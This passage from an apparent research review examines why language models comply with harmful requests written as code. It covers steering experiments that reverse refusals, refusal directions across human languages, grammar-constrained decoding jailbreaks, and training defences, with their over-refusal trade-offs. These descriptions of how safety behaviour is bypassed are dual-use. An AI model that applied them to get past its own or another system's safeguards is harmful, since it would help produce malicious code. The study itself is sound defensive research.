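Chen and colleagues looked for a different signal that shows whether a model is about to write code. This signal is relevant to competing objectives because a model's strong tendency to write code might prevent it from refusing.

To avoid circularity, they built their code-output direction from harmless tasks. They wrote 128 descriptions of ordinary functions and turned each into prompts that asked the model to implement, copy, explain or review the function. The direction separates implementing and copying, which produce code, from explaining and reviewing. On prompts with new tasks and new phrasings, they could identify the instruction from the model's activations 90% to 99% of the time.

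The researchers then compared this direction with the activations from their harmful requests. Writing a request as a specification moved the activations towards code output in all five models. The table's first results column shows this change, measured as a difference in cosine similarity, for requests that kept their risk words. The other columns come from steering experiments described below.

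| Model | Shift towards code output | Refusals reversed by steering | Refusals reversed without the harmful–harmless part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | +0.16 | 64 of 64 | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.35 | 58 of 58 | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.22 | 44 of 44 | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.49 | 63 of 63 | About 97% |
| Llama 2 7B | +0.12 | 64 of 64 | 0% |

Asking for only code probably causes much of the shift. In a control with 16 harmless tasks, asking for code without an explanation raised the score by 0.17 to 0.49, while arranging the request in several labelled fields changed the score by at most 0.025. Since harmless requests for only code produce a shift of about the same size, the shift cannot be specific to jailbreaks. It could still contribute to them if it makes refusal less likely when a request is harmful.

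Overall distances show a different pattern from Liang and colleagues' projections. On Qwen3, openly harmful prose lay 715 units from the average harmless prose request. Removing the risk words reduced this to 447, but the specifications without risk words were 951 units away. On every model, these specifications were also farther than the reworded prose from the average harmless specification. The model refused almost none of them, yet they lay far from harmless requests. As the code prompt at (−2, 3) illustrates, a request can have a low refusal score because it has moved in some other direction, and distance alone doesn't show whether that direction involves harm, length or the role given to the model.

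Chen and colleagues steered the models with a separate direction, which runs from harmful prose with risk words to specifications without them. Adding it while the models answered new prose requests reversed every refusal on all five models, and 71% to 100% of the resulting answers contained signs of code. A direction built from specifications that kept the risk words also reversed every refusal.

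As a control, the researchers removed the component of this direction that separates harmful from harmless prose, which resembles the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. The remaining direction reversed no refusals on Llama 2, a third on Llama 3, and nearly all on the other three models. Specifications may therefore work largely by lowering the usual harm and refusal signals on the Llama models. On the Qwen models and Mistral, some other part of the change was enough to reverse refusals, so competing objectives could explain more of the effect there.

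Some random directions of the same size also reversed refusals. On Llama 3, five of eight random directions reversed none, but the other three reversed 1, 16 and 53 out of 58. On Qwen3, a random direction reversed 42 of 63, and many of the answers broke down into unusable text. Doubling the strength of the main direction on Qwen3 still reversed every refusal, but every answer was unusable. A reversed refusal can therefore mean that the intervention damaged the model. This is less likely for the main results because the answers contained code, but random directions varied so much that the percentages for any one direction need careful controls.

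In its conclusion, *SpecCloak* claims causal support for a mechanism in which the specification switches the model into a coding mode that overrides its response to harm. In the analysis section, however, Chen and colleagues accept that they have not established that the code-output shift causes the loss of refusal. They steered along a different direction from the one they used to measure the shift, and a specification changes several things at once. They also did not measure the harm signal at the end of the request, where it would be most useful for deciding between the explanations.

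### Tests across human languages

None of these studies systematically tested whether a refusal direction built from prose controls refusal on code. Researchers have run the equivalent test for human languages, and it would be fairly easy to repeat for code.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the prompts that Arditi and colleagues used from English into 13 other languages. Models complied more often in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

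The researchers then removed the English refusal direction while models answered in the other languages, and compliance rose sharply in all of them. Directions built from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance close to 90% or higher in almost every case. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel, so the models seemed to use much the same refusal mechanism in every language.

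Wang and colleagues found a possible reason why the models refused less often in some languages: activations for harmful and harmless requests were often less clearly separated outside English. The refusal mechanism carried over better than the ability to tell which requests should trigger it. If the same is true of code, that would support the version of the coverage hypothesis in which missing training leaves a model poor at detecting harm.

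The transfer has limits. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, for which there is much less training text. The model already complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These high starting points leave little room for a further rise, so Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each intervention used:

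Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, so Δ is 0.75 / 0.76, or about 0.99. The Belarusian direction also worked well on most languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably work on any language, including their own. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 0.88 to 0.72.

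Ivanova also added the English direction to see whether it could restore refusal. Compliance fell to 0.01 in Belarusian, but only to 0.41 in Bashkir and 0.43 in Tajik. The English direction therefore still had an effect in languages where the model rarely refused, but a much weaker one.

For code, this suggests building the direction from prose prompts first. If a model refuses very few code prompts, a direction built from them may be too noisy to use, and its failure would not show that code has a separate refusal mechanism. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding harmful prompts with negative refusal scores before building each language's direction.

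Rare languages are an imperfect comparison for code. A model may fail to refuse in Bashkir because it understands Bashkir badly, whereas current models understand code well. Japanese and Korean are probably better comparisons, since Llama 3.1 can use both yet complied more often in them than in English.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) built a refusal direction from the BeaverTails safety dataset and tested its effects on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A similar test for code could start from Chen and colleagues' requests, which vary wording and form separately and include harmless examples.

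Researchers could test whether refusal works through the same mechanism in prose and code by removing the prose refusal direction from code prompts that the model refuses. Adding the direction to code prompts that bypass refusal would show whether the mechanism still works in code. Repeating both tests with random directions of the same size would help separate the direction's effect from general damage to the model. Ivanova's correction would be useful where compliance is already high before the intervention.

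The harmfulness direction would then help to separate the explanations. If openly harmful code scores well above harmless code but disguised harmful code does not, that favours concealment, especially if the same disguise has the same effect in prose. If even openly harmful code scores no higher than harmless code, and the model can explain what the code does, poor detection due to missing training becomes more likely.

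## Training experiments: does adding code examples restore refusal?

Models answer fewer harmful code prompts after training on examples of them, but the most direct experiment is small and doesn't show that the improvement came from the examples being in code. Other training experiments give mixed evidence. Ordinary refusal training can leave code prompts as effective as before, but some other methods make them much less effective using the same harmful examples as ordinary training, or using no examples known to be in code.

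### What a clean test needs

Jailbreak studies and activation measurements use finished models, which differ in many ways besides the amount of code in their safety data. In a training experiment, researchers can start from one model, change only the training examples, and measure the effect on refusal.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 harmful requests, each written both in prose and as code. She trains one copy of a model to refuse the prose versions and another to refuse the code versions. Both copies also train on the same harmless examples, some in prose and some in code. If the code-trained copy then refuses more harmful code requests than the prose-trained copy, neither the topics nor the number of examples can explain the difference. Without the prose-trained copy for comparison, she couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the code examples or from extra refusal training of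 any kind.

The test prompts should include kinds of code that neither copy was trained on, so that a copy can't pass just by recognising a familiar format. For example, if the training used unfinished functions, the test could include configuration files.

The researcher also needs harmless coding requests, including some that sound dangerous, such as a request for a script that checks the user's own network for weaknesses. Otherwise, a model that refused all coding requests would get a perfect score. The researcher also needs to test coding ability separately, because a model that got worse at programming may produce fewer harmful programs without learning to refuse.

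### Adding code prompts to refusal training

Liang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on code examples would restore refusal. They generated ten of their own code prompts for each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, which gave 500 adversarial examples. They added 100 harmless code samples and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the mixture. They then attacked the model with new code prompts based on 50 other AdvBench requests, and the attack success rate fell from 90% to 62%.

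The fall in the attack's success rate from 90% to 62% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If both rates come from 50 requests, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 44 percentage points. The attack also made five attempts at each request, which can hide part of a defence's effect. If those attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 37% to 18%. They weren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

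The experiment lacks most of the controls described above for testing the coverage hypothesis. The test requests were new, but they used the same kind of code prompt as the training examples. It included no copy of the model trained on 500 prose examples and no measurement of how often the model refused harmless coding requests.

The remaining 62% doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because the 500 examples covered only 50 different harmful requests, and a larger or more varied set might have worked much better. But after training on hundreds of these prompts, the model still answered most new ones of the same kind, so a small number of code examples is not enough to fix the problem.

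### Prose safety training tested on code

The opposite experiment is to give a model more refusal training without adding known code prompts, then test it on code. *HARC* reports several such comparisons, although its main aim was to test its own method.

For ordinary refusal training, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on harmful prompts paired with refusals and on harmless conversations. The harmful prompts came from the public training set for Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes a model's internal representations. They checked that this set contained none of their test prompts, but they don't report whether it contained other code.

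They also tried preference training on 3,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one harmful answer. If malicious-code requests are as common in that sample as in the whole dataset, about 50 of the pairs contain one.

The table gives results for three prose attacks, which I have averaged from the published scores, and for the code prompts of Ren and colleagues. A judge rated each response from 1 to 5, and the harm score is

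(average rating − 1) / 4

so a response that engages with a request without fully meeting it counts as about half. These scores are therefore not success rates. The last column for each model gives the share of harmless prompts it refused on XSTest, a set of safe questions that can sound unsafe.

| Training | Llama: prose attacks | Llama: code prompts | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: prose attacks | Qwen: code prompts | Qwen: harmless refused |
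|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.46 | 0.35 | 11% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.06 | 0.46 | 24% | 0.17 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Preference training | 0.04 | 0.16 | 49% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 17% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.07 | 0.28 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 6% |
| Representation Bending | 0.01 | 0.30 | 88% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 100% |
| HARC | 0.03 | 0.29 | 4% | 0.06 | 0.34 | 3% |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.00 | 0.06 | 10% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 6% |

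Ordinary refusal training greatly reduced the harm from prose attacks on both models, while the harm from code prompts rose. This is some of the best evidence for the coverage hypothesis. Before the training, code prompts were less effective on average than prose attacks, so they can't have been more effective afterwards simply because they were stronger to begin with.

It is less clear why the code scores rose. The training rewarded the models for refusing harmful prompts and for responding helpfully in ordinary conversations, so they may have learned to refuse requests that resembled the harmful examples and help with those that didn't. That would also explain why they refused more of the harmless prompts that sounded unsafe. Each result comes from a single training run and 100 prompts per attack, so the size of the rise could be partly due to chance, but the scores rose for both models.

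Preference training, by contrast, more than halved Llama's harm score for code prompts, though it reduced Qwen's only slightly. Part of Llama's drop may come from the model becoming too quick to refuse, since it turned down almost half of the harmless XSTest questions.

A similar gap appears in models trained to reason about safety before they answer. Liang and colleagues tested two methods for this training, SafeChain and SafePath, on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the success rates of their code attack and of two attacks that use prose prompts.

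| Model | Code attack | AutoDAN-Turbo (prose) | PAIR (prose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| SafeChain | 94% | 86% | 64% |
| SafePath | 42% | 4% | 8% |

SafePath, which intervenes early in the model's reasoning, nearly eliminated the prose attacks but left the code attack working on 42% of requests. All three attacks had similar success rates beforehand, but the code attack may still have been further from failing, which success rates don't measure. SafePath also cut the code attack's success rate by 50 percentage points, so its protection partly carried over to code.

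### Methods that change internal representations

Circuit Breakers and Representation Bending don't mainly teach a model to produce refusal sentences. Circuit Breakers trains it to move its representations of harmful inputs away from where they would normally lie. Representation Bending follows a similar idea. In simplified form, it minimises

½‖change on harmless prompts‖² − α‖change on harmful prompts‖²

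where each change is the difference between the model's activations and those of the original model, and α is a weight. The method therefore tries to disturb harmful processing while leaving harmless processing alone. Further terms pull harmful prompts towards refusal and keep the model's ordinary output close to the original.

On Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers cut the success rate of the code attack by Liang and colleagues from 90% to 8%, and Representation Bending cut it to 38%. Both did better than fine-tuning on 500 examples of the attack. In plots of the model's activations, code prompts that had succeeded moved closer to prompts the model refused.

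If neither method trained on code, these results would be strong evidence that coverage is not the whole explanation. They would show that safety training on prose can carry over to code when it changes the model in a suitable way, and that the lack of code examples matters partly because ordinary refusal training is weak.

The available descriptions of the training data don't make clear whether it included code. *HARC* describes the Circuit Breakers mixture as harmless conversations, a set of refusals and adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. That description doesn't mention code, but a collection of adversarial prompts could easily contain some. Liang and colleagues describe their defended models only by training method.

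The benefit may also be smaller than the fall to 8% suggests. In *HARC*, a retrained version of Circuit Breakers reduced the harm score for code prompts only from 0.35 to 0.28 on Llama 3.1 and from 0.42 to 0.39 on Qwen. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different code prompts and different versions of Llama, and Liang and colleagues counted only responses with the judge's maximum score as successes. The retrained version may also have been weaker than the original, since *HARC* reports trouble getting it to work well on Qwen.

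Representation Bending shows why a fall in harmful answers needs a check for over-refusal. On Qwen, it almost eliminated harmful answers to code prompts, but the model refused every harmless question in XSTest. The Llama version refused 88% of them. These refusals may come from the retraining, but Liang and colleagues don't report over-refusal for their version, so its fall to 38% could also have come with more refusals of harmless questions.

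### Linking recognition of harm to refusal

*HARC* trains a model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions become active together. On a harmful prompt, its main training penalty for the request is

max(0, 0.5 − harm signal) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal signal)

The penalty disappears only when both signals reach 0.5. On harmless prompts, the training penalises either signal if it rises above zero. The training applies the same approach to the opening of the answer, so the model has a chance to react to harm it missed in the request.

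HARC used the same harmful and harmless examples as the ordinary refusal training in the table, so the content of the data can't explain why its harm scores on code prompts were lower (0.29 versus 0.46 on Llama and 0.34 versus 0.51 on Qwen). Models trained with HARC also refused fewer harmless XSTest questions than the original models did.

The improvement on code was still much smaller than on prose. In the internal measurements after training, persona prompts and reworded prose prompts had moved into the region occupied by openly harmful requests, but code prompts stayed close to harmless ones, both before and during the answer. This suggests that code improved less because the training strengthens signals that are already present, and the code prompts produced little signal.

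The researchers suggest including such prompts when building the harmfulness and refusal directions, though they leave this for future work. This would add code coverage, and it fits the version of the hypothesis in which a model is poor at detecting harm in code, but it wouldn't distinguish that version from concealment.

HARC reduced the code score by more in absolute terms on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where it fell from 0.69 to 0.24. The 70B model's score for reworded prose fell from 0.79 to less than 0.01. The original 70B model was also much more vulnerable to code prompts than the 8B model, which scored 0.35. This fits the worry that models that understand code better are easier to attack with it.

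The strongest result against a pure coverage explanation came from adding preference training after HARC. Llama's code score fell to 0.06, and its XSTest refusals were slightly below the original model's. Qwen's code score fell from 0.42 to 0.19, also without more XSTest refusals. The researchers don't report adding any attack prompts in code form to either stage. Existing safety data may therefore be enough to recover much of the lost protection, if the training method uses the data well. But on a second test, CoCoNot, Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 7% to 20%.

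### Teaching written safety rules

Liu and colleagues based PurpCode on deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024 that teaches a model to apply written rules. This might reduce the need for code examples. In the first stage, the model learned from worked examples of reasoning about safety rules. The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts, including 78,000 about security flaws in code and only 8,000 about malicious activity. Most of the others were ordinary programming tasks, and 11,000 were basic security questions included to discourage the model from refusing harmless requests.

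The table shows the effect of each stage on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Before training | After learning rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code on CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| Secure code on prompts from attack teams | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 |
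| Safe responses to malicious requests from attack teams | 96.1 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests answered | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 |
| Harmless coding requests answered with secure code | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 |
| Programming problems solved on HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Programming problems solved on MBPP+ | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Most of the gain was in writing secure code. The model already responded safely to at least 96% of malicious requests before training, so it had almost no room to improve. Every model in the comparison also received standing instructions about safety, which may have raised the rates measured before training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether code examples restore refusal, even though it used far more code-related safety training than the test by Liang and colleagues.

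It does show that such training doesn't have to cause over-refusal. After reinforcement learning, the model answered more harmless requests in both cybersecurity and general tests. Its score rose slightly on one set of programming problems and fell by about two points on the other.

Other secure-coding methods had worse side effects on the same starting model. SafeCoder raised the share of secure code on CodeLMSec to 97.9%, but the resulting model answered only 26.3% of harmless cybersecurity requests. ProSec avoided that problem but lowered the share of safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks from 99.1% to 82.5%. Adding examples about secure code can therefore weaken protection against malicious requests. A developer could overlook this by counting both secure-code examples and examples about malicious requests as "code safety data".

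PurpCode also gives some evidence that training transfers between programming languages. Its training concentrated on Python, but the 32-billion-parameter version also wrote more secure code in the other languages tested, including C, Java, PHP and Rust. If refusal transfers as easily, a developer wouldn't need examples in every language. However, writing secure code is a different skill from refusing, and the model may have learned only general programming habits.

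On malicious requests with added jailbreaks, PurpCode-32B responded safely at least 93.9% of the time to the single-message attacks tested and 87.8% of the time to attacks spread over several messages, a format that its reinforcement learning didn't include. That looks like a modest gap in training coverage for long conversations. The comparison doesn't include the model from which PurpCode-32B started, so it can't show how much protection the training added. It also includes no requests rewritten as code.

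### A safe answer when only code is allowed

The preference-training experiment in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* is the best test of the output side of the coverage hypothesis. Some services let users restrict a model's output to valid code, which prevents the model from writing "I can't help with that" even if its training strongly favours a refusal.

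The researchers expanded the 744 malicious-code requests from PKU-SafeRLHF to 2,000 and trained models to rank three kinds of response to each one. A refusal in prose came first, followed by unrelated harmless code, then harmful code. For each pair of a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻, the training minimises

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The score s measures how much more likely the response has become than it was in the original model. Training therefore pushes up the better response relative to the worse one. With output restricted to code, prose refusals are unavailable, and the model should choose the harmless code.

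As a control, the researchers trained other copies on the same requests with prose refusals ranked above harmful code, but with no harmless code. The table gives the average attack success rate on two sets of malicious-code requests, RMCBench and MalwareBench.

| Model | Output allowed | No added training | Prose refusals only | Refusals and harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Anything | 28% | 5% | 2% |
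| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Code only | 83% | 77% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Anything | 72% | 34% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code only | 84% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Anything | 54% | 10% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Code only | 67% | 47% | 8% |

Training Qwen2.5-Coder on prose refusals worked well when the model could respond in prose but barely helped when it couldn't. Adding harmless code to the training solved most of the problem. Because the control used the same malicious requests, this is good evidence that a model can lack a safe response in the required output format.

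On the other two models, however, training with prose refusals alone reduced success under the code-only restriction, by 39 percentage points on Qwen2.5 and 20 points on Llama. Those models had partly learned to avoid harmful code, perhaps because the control training ranked it below refusals. A lack of safe code examples explains a large part of the failure, but how much varies by model.

The training also remained effective when the restriction changed. The researchers let another model revise the permitted code for ten rounds to exclude the defended model's harmless responses, and attack success stayed between about 4% and 13%. GPT-5, by contrast, often returned an empty placeholder under the original restriction, and attack success on RMCBench rose from 55% to 70% when a revised restriction ruled out that placeholder. Varied training examples seem to have kept the defended models from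 relying on one such response.

Using more harmless code examples for each request also tended to reduce attack success. That fits the idea that variety matters, but each added example also created more training pairs, so the effect could come from the amount of training.

After training, the average share of programming problems solved on the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% on Qwen2.5-Coder and from 53.7% to 46.9% on Llama, but rose from 49.3% to 51.5% on Qwen2.5. The training included 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to limit the loss of coding ability. The coding tests would reveal a model that returned unrelated code to everyone, but they contain few harmless requests likely to be mistaken for malicious ones, and the paper doesn't measure over-refusal on such requests.

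The malicious requests themselves stayed in prose, so the gains don't show that these models would refuse requests in code form.

### Protecting refusal during later training

A model can also lose refusal after a developer adds it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users fine-tune a model on harmful examples, and whether teaching it to refuse a few requests can protect its refusal of malicious-code requests more widely.

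They first trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about cybersecurity and one about general harms. Training on the general set damaged refusal of malicious-code requests most, with attack success between 92% and 98% on three tests. Refusal of malicious-code requests therefore isn't isolated from other refusals. Because training on general harmful requests can remove it, it is more plausible that general refusal training can also strengthen it.

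Training can break the link between harm and refusal without erasing a model's information about harm. In three models with attack success above 96%, a simple classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using late-layer activations. The researchers trained a new classifier for each model, so this result doesn't show that the models themselves still used the information.

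The defence by Tian and colleagues, called SafeHold, uses eight harmful prompts from AdvBench and one fixed refusal. During every training step, the model minimises

loss on the user's examples + 0.6 × change in its first-word preferences + loss on the full refusal

The middle term compares the model's predictions for the first word of its answer with those of the original model. The last term teaches the model the complete refusal, because a model can begin with a refusal and then give harmful content. After training on harmful cybersecurity examples without the defence, Qwen2.5-Coder did this on 22 of the 32 requests where it had assigned at least a 90% probability to starting with a refusal.

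Across five models and three sets of malicious-code requests, SafeHold reduced average attack success after harmful training from 95% to 23%. Using both protective terms worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and request set. Eight general safety examples are far too few to cover the variety of malicious-code requests, so the defence must have preserved refusals the models had already learned. This result is evidence that a small amount of general safety data can maintain refusal of malicious-code requests, but not that eight examples could create it.

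The defended models also solved about 10 percentage points more HumanEval problems on average than the models fine-tuned without protection. This means that harmful training damaged them less, not that they improved on the original models. Full refusals made up 2.73% of their valid responses to harmless XSTest questions, with partial refusals counted separately. XSTest questions are ordinary prose, so the low rate doesn't show whether the defended models would help a programmer whose legitimate code looks malicious.
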